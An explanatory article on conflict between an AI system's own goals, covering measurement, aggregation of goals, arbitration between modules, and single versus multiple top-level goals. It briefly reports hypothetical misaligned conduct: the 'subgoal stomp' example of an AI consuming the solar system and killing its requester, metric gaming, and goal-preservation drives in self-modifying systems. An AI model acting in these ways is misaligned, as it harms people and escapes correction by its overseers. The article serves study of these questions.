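# Reducing conflict between an AI system's own goals: methods, limits and measurement

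## What does it mean for an AI's goals to conflict?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system often pursues several goals at once, and progress on one can set back another. A delivery robot that drives faster drains its battery sooner. A translation model that learns to prefer easy words may lose part of the meaning. Goal conflict is the extent to which progress on one goal reduces progress on another within the same system. This definition treats conflict as a quantity that an engineer might lower by design or training without ever bringing it to zero. Whether conflict should be treated this way depends on what counts as a goal and how one measures the effect of one goal on another.

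### Goals, rewards and the arbitrator

A goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about. The system pursues a top-level goal for its own sake and adopts a subgoal because it helps to reach another goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "terminal" and "instrumental" goals. For example, a robot whose top-level goal is to deliver parcels might adopt the subgoal of reaching a certain street corner. Once the parcel has arrived, the robot no longer needs to reach that corner.

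Many AI systems learn what to pursue through reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that score what it did. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Because some actions lead to reward only later, the agent may estimate each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking that action now and then following a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at one end. If each step of delay shrinks the reward by a tenth, a step towards it has a Q-value of 1 from the nearest square, 0.9 from the next and 0.81 from the farthest. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value walks straight to the reward.

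A system with several goals also needs an arbitrator, the component that chooses one action based on all of them. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes a design in which each subagent learns from its own reward and gives the arbitrator a Q-value for every possible action. The arbitrator adds these up and picks the action with the largest sum. As an invented example, suppose a robot at a kerb can cross now or wait. The speed subagent gives crossing 8 and waiting 5, the safety subagent gives them 2 and 6, and the battery subagent gives both 3. Crossing totals 13 and waiting 14, so the robot waits, even though crossing scores higher on speed.

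Anyone can read the goals in that design, but often a system's goals are not visible. In *Goals and Meta-Goals*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) separates explicit goals, which a system models itself as pursuing, from implicit goals, the functions it seems to an outside observer to be maximizing. At his first company, Webmind, he thought he was pursuing money and advanced AI with roughly equal weight, but in hindsight his actions looked more like 70% AI and 30% money. Goertzel calls a goal system "well-aligned" when its explicit goals match its implicit ones, which is different from alignment with what a designer wanted.

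Conflict between implicit goals is hard to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One definition they examine treats a mouse as directed towards cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for cheese" predicts its movements well. But if the maze holds no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering fits the hypothesis perfectly. An observer also can't tell from the mouse's movements whether it is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Goertzel grants that an observer can model any series of actions as an attempt to maximize something, and asks only whether the model is simple and natural. If a robot dithers between two streets, one observer may see two conflicting goals, while another sees a single odd goal that dithering serves well.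 Researchers therefore need other evidence of what a system's implicit goals are before they can claim that those goals conflict.

### Inconsistency by degrees

Goertzel describes a goal system as a set of top-level goals and the subgoals derived from them. The system is *fundamentally inconsistent* to the extent that achieving any one top-level goal reduces achievement of any other. *Subgoal inconsistency* is the extent to which achieving a subgoal of one top-level goal reduces, on average, achievement of the subgoals of other top-level goals. *Subgoal alienation* happens when a subgoal remains after the goal it served is gone. Goertzel has known people who took dull, well-paid jobs to save for something else, gradually stopped caring about it, and kept the jobs as ends in themselves.

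The phrases "to the extent that" and "on average" in these definitions make both kinds of inconsistency a matter of degree. Alienation seems more like an event, and it can add to both. The orphaned subgoal becomes a new top-level goal that nobody chose, and it may conflict with the system's other goals.

A system's top-level goals can also be compatible while its subgoals conflict. For example, a robot may be able to deliver promptly and keep its battery healthy over a whole day, even though the subgoals "take the shortest route" and "pass a charging point" require different streets every hour. Goertzel warns that such a system may have a very hard time achieving its goals, even if its top-level goals are consistent.

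He gives no formula and doesn't say which pairs of subgoals enter the average, how to weight them, or how to measure "level of achievement". His definition also leaves out conflicts between subgoals of the *same* goal. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017), a review of psychological research on conflict between people's personal goals, gives an example: going to Jane's party and helping Tom move both serve the goal of staying in touch with friends, but a person may not have time for both. The broader term *subgoal divergence* includes such cases. It is the extent to which the subgoals a system pursues work against each other or against the goals they are meant to serve.

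### Support, conflict and rationality

Conflict is only one of the ways in which goals can bear on each other. The philosopher Karin Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, writes about people and governments, but her four relations carry over to machines easily enough:

- **Operationalization:** one goal specifies another, by describing what would count as reaching it or how to pursue it.
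- **Means and ends:** the agent sets one goal for the purpose of contributing to another.
- **Support:** achieving one goal makes another easier to achieve, whether or not anyone planned it.
- **Conflict:** actions towards one goal make another harder or impossible to achieve.

Every means supports its end, but goals can also support each other by accident. Her example is a government that wants to protect endangered species in the North Sea, has to hire marine biologists to do it, and so lowers unemployment among professionals. Operationalization can fail outright. For example, a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes might aim to raise the percentage of sex crimes solved, and do so by striking from its list any case still unsolved after three weeks. The percentage rises, but the department solves no more crimes. In the vocabulary above, this is subgoal divergence of the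 second sort, in which a subgoal has stopped serving its parent.

Edvardsson Björnberg also proposes a way to measure how strongly one goal supports another. Goal A supports goal B if B is more likely once the agent has achieved A than it was before, P(B | A) > P(B). She suggests that conditional probability might also measure conflict, since conflicts vary in strength. The natural version reverses the inequality and takes the size of the gap as the degree of conflict. However, she notes that A can help cause B and still lower B's probability, if it displaces other causes that would have been more likely to bring B about.

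Some conflicts are logical. One Swedish authority wanted food premises cooled from 8 °C to 4 °C for hygiene, while another wanted them warmed to 12 °C for the workers, and a room cannot be at both temperatures at once. Most conflicts are contingent, arising from limited resources, laws, traditions or other facts about the world. Conflicts can also be hard or soft. A council with money for either a football field or an ice rink faces a hard conflict, because it cannot sensibly build half of each. Choosing between old-age care and playgrounds is a soft conflict, because the council can spend a bit less on playgrounds.

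In her view, holding conflicting goals is not always irrational, though it has a real drawback. Goals resemble intentions more than desires, because adopting one commits the agent to act, so two conflicting goals steer action in opposite directions. She weighs three considerations against this drawback. An agent often cannot know in advance whether its goals will conflict. Institutions adopt conflicting goals all the time. And the surest way to avoid conflict is to adopt only goals that commit the agent to nothing, which defeats the purpose of having goals. The trouble is worst when a conflict is hard and the agent has no principle for ranking the goals. She suggests defining coherence over the goals and the priority principles together, so that a system with conflicts and a good rule for settling them could count as coherent. Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator has a crude rule of this kind,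 which is to add up the numbers.

### Misalignment, noise and scarcity

Misalignment is a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that "conflict with the intentions" of developers, users or society. That conflict is between the system and people outside it. Some authors locate misalignment in a system's goals and others in its behaviour, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out, but both views require knowing what people wanted. Finding goal conflict requires knowing only what the system is pursuing. The same paper describes an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Such an agent may have no internal conflict, even though it pursues the wrong goal. Conversely, a robot with exactly the goals its makers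 intended can have plenty of conflict among them. Removing every goal except speed would eliminate the robot's goal conflict but make it dangerous to pedestrians.

Random error is easier to mistake for conflict. If a robot clips a kerb once in twenty runs because rain interferes with its camera, the mistake serves none of its goals. When goals conflict, pushing towards one leads to losses on another over many runs, a pattern that pure noise doesn't produce. Researchers measure noise separately, for instance as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. But noise and conflict can occur together. In the kerb example above, the totals were 13 and 14, so a small error in one Q-value would flip the decision and make a robot with perfectly stable goals look erratic.

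Scarcity is harder to separate from conflict, because it can cause conflict. In Edvardsson Björnberg's example, Stuart cannot both buy a lavish couch and pay next month's rent, though he could do both if he had more money. Psychologists call this a resource conflict and distinguish it from an inherent conflict, where the end states or the ways of reaching them are incompatible. Scarcity alone is not enough for conflict. A robot with one goal and a weak battery is short of charge, but it has no second goal to set back. In people, resource and inherent conflicts are hard to tell apart. Of the 35 studies that Gorges and Grund reviewed, only five explicitly addressed inherent conflict, and the one that sorted people's self-chosen goals into the two kinds relied on trained raters. The distinction is easier for engineers to test, since they can fit a bigger battery and see whether the conflict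 goes away.

### Illustration: a delivery robot

One example is a pavement delivery robot with three goals: speed, battery and safety. The numbers in this example are invented, but the trade-offs are ordinary. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) considers robots at 5, 7.5 and 10 km/h. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a robot in a health facility a cost function that trades route efficiency against the risk of meeting people and obstacles.

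Each row of the table shows how many steps the other goals gain or lose when the robot makes one step of progress on the goal at the left. A step is 1 km/h for speed, 5 percentage points of charge left at the end of a shift for battery, and one fewer near miss per thousand trips for safety.

| One step of progress on | Speed | Battery | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | – | −2 | −3 |
| Battery | −1 | – | +1 |
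| Safety | −2 | −1 | – |

The table need not be symmetrical, because the robot pursues each goal by different means. It slows down to save charge, which also makes it safer. It also slows down when the goal is safety, but then it scans its surroundings more often, which uses charge.

The sizes of the negative entries add up to 9. Dividing by all six cells, with the one helpful effect counted as zero, gives a conflict score of 1.5. Dividing by only the five negative cells would be a worse measure, because the average could rise when conflict falls. If a redesign removed one of the mild −1 effects and changed nothing else, that average would rise from 1.8 to 2.

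Suppose the robot is fitted with a longer-range sensor and nothing else in its design changes. It detects pedestrians earlier, so raising speed by one step lowers safety by one step instead of three, and raising safety by one step lowers speed by one step instead of two. The sensor uses a lot of power, so raising safety by one step now lowers battery by two steps instead of one. The negative entries add up to 7, and the score drops to about 1.17. By this measure, the sensor has reduced goal conflict by more than a fifth.

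Then suppose a colleague counts battery in single percentage points. Neither robot changes, but the number for every effect on battery becomes five times as large, and the number for the effect of one step of battery on anything else becomes a fifth as large.

| Conflict score | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Battery in steps of 5 points | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Battery in steps of 1 point | 3.37 | 3.70 |

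In the colleague's units, the new sensor makes goal conflict worse, which reverses the earlier conclusion. The choice of units can also change what a system does. If the speed subagent at the kerb had used units half the size, its values of 8 and 5 would have become 16 and 10, crossing would have won by 21 to 19, and the robot would have driven into the road.

The same thing happens in the training of language models. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, the method adds them up and then rescales the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the larger spread then dominates the training signal. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with that signal of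 about 0.2 and 0.98. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, and its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model used no Japanese characters and answered in simple English. When they divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, both rewards had equal influence, and the trained model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

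The robot's engineers could borrow this remedy and express each goal in standard deviations over, say, a month of logged trips. The colleague's preference would then make no difference, but the choice of month would, because a quiet February and a crowded July have different spreads. The engineers would also have to judge whether one standard deviation of battery charge matters as much as one of near misses, because rescaling can't settle that.

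The signs in the table are the same in any units, and so is the result of a round trip, in which a robot gains a step on one goal and then makes up the loss on the other. With the old sensor, a robot that gains one step of speed loses three of safety, and it must give up six steps of speed to regain them. With the new sensor, it gives up one step of speed to regain the safety it lost. So the new sensor is an improvement for speed and safety, the pair that most concerns pedestrians, whatever the colleague prefers.

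Pooling the cells into one score also has drawbacks, which psychologists know from long use of a similar table. In a procedure that Emmons and King introduced, people list their goals, rate whether each one helps, harms or doesn't affect each of the others, and add up the ratings. Gorges and Grund object that the total cannot show whether a single conflict causes all the harm. They also report an experiment in which people who had listed more concrete goals reported more conflict, so the score depends partly on how finely someone divides up the goals. Any table of pairs can also miss conflicts, because, as Edvardsson Björnberg points out, three goals can conflict even when every two of them are compatible. For example, a robot might be able to be fast and safe by scanning constantly, fast and frugal by scanning little, or safe and frugal by moving very slowly, but have no way to be all three.

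## Can goal conflict be removed altogether?

The simplest proposal is to give the system one utility function, a rule that assigns a single number to every outcome, and have it choose the action with the highest number on average. A designer with several goals can score each outcome on each goal, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The system can then always choose an action, breaking ties at random. Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator does this with every weight set to one.

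### One utility function

The economist John Harsanyi gave the weighted sum its main theoretical support in 1955. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, cite him for what they call the standard way to combine several agents' utilities. His theorem is about people in a society, but the same mathematics applies to goals in a machine. It assumes that each goal, and the system as a whole, values a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. It also assumes that if every goal rates two options equally, so does the system. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the goals' utilities, plus a constant.

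To see why, suppose trip A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, trip B scores 0 and 10, and trip C scores 5 and 5. A coin toss between A and B gives each goal 5 on average, the same as C. C and the toss are equally good for each goal, so the system must value them equally, which puts the value of C exactly halfway between A and B. The same reasoning applies to other mixtures, so every trade-off is a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. A designer who prefers C to the toss has to build that preference into the scores or give up one of the assumptions.

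The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They depend on the units of each goal, as the kerb example showed, so somebody has to put the goals on a common scale by judging how many minutes of delay are as bad as one near miss.

When goals discount the future at different rates, the designer also has to decide how to keep the system's plans consistent. Suppose a robot has time each day for either a brake service or deliveries. Its maintenance goal assigns a value of 10 to a service and discounts tomorrow's rewards by a tenth, while its delivery goal assigns 12 to a day of deliveries and discounts tomorrow's rewards by half. The robot values a service tomorrow at 9 and deliveries tomorrow at 6, so it plans to have the service. The next day, the service has a value of 10 and deliveries have a value of 12, so it makes deliveries instead. If it adds up its goals again each morning, it will keep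 postponing the service. To avoid this, the designer has to give both goals the same discount rate or make the robot stick to its original plan.

Even with well-chosen weights, the goals still conflict in the sense defined earlier. A robot that waits at the kerb loses time, whatever function it uses to decide. The weighted sum determines how much speed the robot gives up for safety, but the robot must still go just as slowly to reach a given level of safety.

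### Modules as voters

A common scale is hardest to find when different people write the parts of a system. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, studied agents made of modules, each of which learns to pursue one goal. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain the result with a simulated rabbit that has one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Arbitration is a kind of election, in which the modules vote with their Q-values and the actions are the candidates. A designer would like the arbitrator to meet five conditions:

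- **Universality:** it can handle any possible set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its ranking of two actions depends only on how the modules value those two, and not on any third action.
- **Scale invariance:** its choice stays the same if someone rescales one module's Q-values.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single module gets its way all the time.

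Bhat and colleagues showed that with three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five conditions. Their proof reduces the problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

Independence and scale invariance do most of the damage together. Suppose the speed module gives crossing 8 and waiting 5. Rescaling could turn these into 800 and 500 or, if it can also move the zero point, into 1 and 0. Independence prevents the arbitrator from using a third action as a yardstick. All it can learn from the speed module about this pair is that crossing ranks above waiting, so it has to settle each pair of actions by looking at which modules are on which side. Now add a third action, going back to the charger:

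| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cross | Wait | Go back |
| Safety | Wait | Go back | Cross |
| Battery | Go back | Cross | Wait |

By majority vote, crossing beats waiting, waiting beats going back, and going back beats crossing. The arbitrator therefore has no best action to pick. Arrow proved that no rule avoids this kind of problem in every case, except one that always follows the same module.

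If all Q-values were positive and only their units could vary, the arbitrator could multiply them instead of adding. In the original kerb example, crossing would score 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 and waiting 5 × 6 × 3 = 90, so the robot would wait. Doubling the speed module's values would double both products and leave that choice unchanged. But the choice would still depend on where each module's zero lies. Subtracting 4 from both of the speed module's values keeps the gap between them at 3, yet crossing now scores 24 and waiting 18, so the robot crosses. Learned Q-values have no fixed zero. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward shifts them all equally without changing which policy is best.

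### Which condition to give up

A designer has to drop at least one condition. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that learn from several people's judgements, arguing that every way of combining those judgements gives up one condition and that developers usually leave the choice implicit.

Nobody has much reason to give up unanimity. A single team that writes all its modules to fit together can give up universality, but it then can't use a module from elsewhere without checking it against the rest. Russell and Zimdars add the modules' Q-values together, which gives up scale invariance.

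Most familiar voting rules drop independence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. C wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which gives priority to the most lopsided head-to-head results. An engineer who uses voting to avoid comparing the modules' scales still has to choose a voting rule, and that choice alone can decide what the system does.

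Arrow's theorem covers only deterministic rules, so an arbitrator could also choose at random. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers this for an agent that is unsure which of several ethical theories is right and has no common scale for them. It treats the theories as voters, each with influence proportional to the agent's credence in it, but warns that random voting has significant problems. One problem for the delivery robot is that it might select the speed module at the kerb and the safety module halfway across the road.

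Bhat and colleagues preferred to drop non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that arbitrates by scheduling which module controls the agent at each moment, so it never has to compare Q-values between modules. Each module only has to identify its own best action, and the designer states the trade-offs between goals explicitly in the scheduler.

They left the scheduling algorithm open, and Simpkins and Isbell later supplied one. Their arbitrator is a reinforcement learner that chooses which module controls the rabbit. It receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the rabbit meets the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. It learns to give control to the wolf module when the wolf is close and to the food module when the wolf is far away. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) writes that this reward represents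 the "greater good" and may be uncorrelated with the modules' own rewards.

This is practical, but it brings back the single utility function. The numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 encode a person's judgement about how much danger a meal is worth. Scheduling also rules out compromise. If crossing is best for speed and waiting is best for safety, creeping forward for a better view might be second best for both. A scheduler that gives each step to one module never picks creeping forward, because neither module ranks it first.

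### Would a divided system unite by itself?

A capable system might remove conflict between its goals without designers' help, but this is disputed. A common argument for it is that a system without a single utility function wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up where it started. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that a system can avoid this kind of exploitation without having a single utility function.

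Wentworth's example is a committee choosing a pizza, where one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any change. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or a mushroom pizza for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. Nobody can take the committee's money by leading it through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. He considered financial markets a real example, because traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, and what the market as a whole holds depends on how that wealth came to be distributed.

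Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee can't be exploited but does miss out on gains. Their example has two members, David and John, whose utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by swapping for anchovy first, John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose, to simplify the set-up, that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they never swap, and David's average score is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they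 end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

The contract may need to be partly random. If the pair start with anchovy three times out of four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. But if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one third, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average then rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

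Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between some third option C and either of them. If no three options fit this pattern, the system's preferences already amount to a utility function. A committee that keeps signing beneficial contracts should therefore end up behaving like a single agent. They see this as a problem for Elliott Thornley's proposal to make AI systems easier to shut down by using incomplete preferences.

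They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weak points. David and John must agree on which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that both would accept. The two also look far enough ahead to sign a contract but ignore the future when they trade. This is odd in a single agent, but it makes sense if a designer or training process sets the preferences beforehand. The contract may also need to change as they learn more. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* raises the related question of whether a system would need an almost magical degree of internal coordination to reliably never turn down free gains. Someone would have to build a way for the modules in a robot to make such a contract.

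If the contract goes through, it removes the waste but not the conflict. David still prefers anchovy to pepperoni, and he loses a point each time pepperoni replaces anchovy. He accepts the contract because he gains 2 points each time anchovy replaces mushroom.

### When every subagent gains

Lee and colleagues ask when all the subagents inside a neural network can gain from being combined. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text, and treat the outcomes it makes likely as the ones it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because language models train to maximize the log-probability of their training text. The combined system adds up these utilities with weights β, as in Harsanyi's sum, and turns the total back into probabilities:

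P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

A subagent gains if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution P than under its own.

With only two possible outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both gain from being combined, because the combined probabilities lie between theirs. If both favour the same outcome, the subagent that favours it more strongly loses, since the combination gives that outcome a lower probability than that subagent does. Both lose if they favour different outcomes, because each one's favoured outcome becomes less likely than under its own probabilities.

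With three or more possible outcomes, combining subagents can benefit all of them. Suppose one subagent assigns a probability of 70% to an on-time delivery, 29.9% to an early but bumpy one and 0.1% to a late but smooth one. The other also assigns 70% to the on-time delivery but reverses the other two figures. With equal weights, the combined system assigns about 95% to the on-time delivery and about 2.4% to each alternative. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53 because the combined system concentrates on the outcome both rate highest. The gain depends on how low a probability each subagent assigns to the other's second choice. If the 0.1% were 1% and the 29.9% were 29%, the combined system would assign nearly 7% to each alternative, and both subagents' expected utility would fall.

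Lee and colleagues also prove that simply averaging the distributions never makes some subagents better off without making others worse off. Averaging is like choosing a subagent by lot and letting it decide, which can be very bad for the others. Some sets of subagents are incompatible under any weights. A subagent may also gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, so a system's subgoals may conflict even when its main goals don't. However, if a system can be divided into subagents that all gain, so can any system close enough to it.

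Another of their theorems is about attempts to strengthen one subagent, such as a helpful persona in a chatbot. If that subagent gains weight while the system's overall behaviour stays almost the same, either subagents that lean the same way must lose weight or a subagent that pulls in the opposite direction must gain it.

These results are about a mathematical model, and Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found such subagents in a trained network. They also prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents, so finding one way to divide a network into harmonious subagents doesn't show that those are the parts it really has.

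### Minimizing conflict or capping it

If eliminating conflict is impractical, a designer can reduce it in two ways. The first is to penalize conflict, so that the system maximizes performance − λ × conflict, where λ is the weight on conflict. The second is to cap conflict, so that the system maximizes performance among the options whose conflict is at most ε. Elimination is the special case ε = 0. The table compares three invented robot designs, with λ = 3.

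| Design | Performance | Conflict | Performance − 3 × conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 9 | 73 |
| Moderate | 90 | 4 | 78 |
| Slow | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The penalty and a cap of 5 both select the moderate design. A cap of zero selects the slow design, which removes the last 4 units of conflict but performs a third worse than the moderate design. When circumstances force the goals to conflict, there may be no design that meets a cap of zero.

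Changing the units of performance can change which design the penalty selects, but not which one the cap selects. If the designer measures performance in units half the size, the figures double to 200, 180 and 120. The penalty now selects the fast design, by 173 to 168, while the cap still selects the moderate one. A cap needs a meaningful scale only for conflict, but it gives no reason to reduce conflict below the limit. Under either method, the performance measure has to cover every goal the designer cares about, or the easiest way to reduce conflict will be to drop a goal.

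Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use a cap. Their subject is conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values, and how an AI system affects it. For example, a person may work to support a family but take on so much work that family life suffers. Kanwal and Tran write D for the disagreement between the layers at each moment and allow an AI system to follow a policy only if

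D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where the sum runs to the end of the period in question and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight.

They suggest several ways to measure D. If each layer implies probabilities for what the person will do, D can be the distance between two layers' probabilities. If only the order of preference is trustworthy, D can count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite order. They leave the choice of measure open, along with the values of γ and ε.

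Those choices affect what the cap permits. With γ = 0.9, a conflict twenty steps away counts for only about 12% of the same conflict now, so a system could meet the cap by postponing conflict. A single total also treats one severe crisis like a long run of minor annoyances. And a system could lower D by weakening a person's long-term values until only the short-term wants were left. Kanwal and Tran's separate constraint would limit this by capping how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline.

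## Should an AI have one top goal or several?

Weights and caps work on a fixed list of goals. A system that makes its own plans keeps adding subgoals, and some may outlast the reason for having them. Researchers who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as people at most tasks, disagreed about how to control subgoals. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a single top-level goal that gives every other goal its value. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog system has several top-level goals, and he has worked on how a system could rewrite itself without losing its goals. Pei Wang argued that an intelligent system will always have many competing goals and can't remember where every one came from.

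A hypothetical delivery robot serves the north of a town and adopts the subgoal of charging at the northern depot so that it can finish its round. Later the company drops the northern round. The three designs differ in how soon the robot stops driving to the depot.

### One top-level goal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described an AI whose only top-level goal is "Friendliness", which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. Every other goal, including improving itself, is a subgoal that has value only as long as the AI predicts it will lead to more Friendliness. With unlimited computing power, the AI could score every action directly against the top-level goal and wouldn't need subgoals. Subgoals are stored results that save it from repeating the calculation.

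Yudkowsky's numerical example can be adapted to the robot. Suppose making the northern round has a value of 23.75 and not making it has a value of 8.94. The round is then worth the difference, 14.81. If charging at the depot has an 83% chance of leading to the round, charging there is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. This value is also the subgoal's priority, because the system picks the most desirable action. If orders fall and the value of making the round drops to 19, the value of charging at the depot drops to 8.35. If the company ends the round, charging there becomes worthless without anyone having to delete the subgoal, unless it also serves some other goal.

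A subgoal should take on value from a goal only where the subgoal can be predicted to lead to that goal. Charging usually gives a robot a full battery, which usually lets it finish its round. But if the robot charges just before the depot closes, it may be locked in with a full battery and unable to finish. Yudkowsky contrasts his design with one in which value spreads by association. If such a system valued loud noises and noticed that thunder comes with lightning, it might start flashing its monitor even though no noise followed.

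One objection is that a system gives up too easily on things it values only for their results. Curiosity usually produces nothing useful, so such a system might soon stop exploring. Yudkowsky's answer is to tell the system in advance that curiosity rarely succeeds but is enormously valuable when it does. Suppose the system starts out 98% sure that one try in a thousand will succeed. After 947 failures in a row it is still 95% sure, and its confidence falls to 10% only after 6,086 failures.

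Yudkowsky calls it a "subgoal stomp" when a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. In his example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing the person who wanted the answer. This could happen because the AI doesn't look far enough ahead to notice the harm. To prevent that, Yudkowsky would let quick rules of thumb suggest plans and then have the AI check the finished plan against its top-level goal, looking further ahead when an action affects a lot of matter. It could also happen because the designer made solving the problem the top-level goal, in which case checking doesn't help. LessWrong's *Subgoal Stomp* compares this second mistake to a software manager paying a bonus for every bug that staff find and fix, which leads the engineers to cooperate to produce lots of easy bugs.

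Stored values can also go out of date. If the system is slow to update them after the round is cancelled, the robot may still set off for the depot. Yudkowsky suggested rechecking the whole chain of goals before any major action and recording the origin of each shortcut so that the system can cancel it when the subgoal behind it no longer applies. He claimed that a well-designed system of this kind would never run more than 1% slower than an associative one, but he had no such system on which to test the claim.

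This design prevents subgoal alienation as long as the bookkeeping works. But any mistake in the top-level goal carries over to every subgoal, and no other goal counteracts it. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its top-level goal as evidence of what the programmers meant, and correct the goal if they had expressed it badly. The AI would have to judge that evidence using its existing goals, however, and he conceded that some of this circularity may be unavoidable.

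### Several top-level goals in OpenCog

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) lists joy, growth, choice, survival and discovery among the goals an AGI as a whole might pursue. According to a 2012 mailing-list message about OpenCog, its developers had also hard-coded simpler top-level goals, most of which were to keep some parameter within a range. A robot might have to keep its battery between 30% and 90%, for example. Such a goal requires no action while the parameter is in range, so two of them should conflict less often than two goals that each involve maximizing something.

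According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), OpenCog estimates how likely a procedure is to achieve a goal in a given context, and in the process works out which subgoals might help. The robot could infer that when it is in the north with a low battery, charging at the depot makes it likely to finish the round.

*Economic Attention Allocation*, by the developer ferrouswheel, describes a scheme that sets priorities through a kind of internal economy. Items in the system's memory earn wages when they help it achieve goals and pay rent for the computing resources they use. The total amount of importance stays constant, so one item can gain importance only if others lose it.

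Under these rules, the charging subgoal would lose importance gradually after the northern round ended, because it would stop earning wages from the round but keep paying rent. If it had 100 units of importance and paid 5 a day, it would last 20 days, during which the robot might make some pointless trips. If charging at the depot also helped with a western round, the subgoal would keep earning wages and remain because it was still useful. The scheme removes obsolete subgoals without a complete record of where each one came from, but it could also remove useful ones that rarely earn wages, such as preparing for a flood. Tracking short-term and long-term importance separately, as the scheme does, might protect some of these.

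Goertzel doesn't expect top-level goals to stay fixed either. He regards human sexuality as a massive case of subgoal alienation, because it began as a means of reproduction and is now an end in itself for most adults. He also argues that no goal can guide the revision of a top-level goal, since the guiding goal would then be the real top-level goal. He thinks top-level goals change through spontaneous activity that serves no goal.

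### Keeping goals through self-modification

Spontaneous change is a bigger risk in a system that can rewrite its own code. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) discusses "goal drift", in which a system unintentionally changes its goals through a series of changes to itself. One remedy is to give the system an extra goal of preserving its goals. A reader of Goertzel's post objected that a system that trades helpfulness off against anything else will be less helpful, partly because it will spend resources defending its goals. If so, the remedy for drift would add to the conflict between the system's goals.

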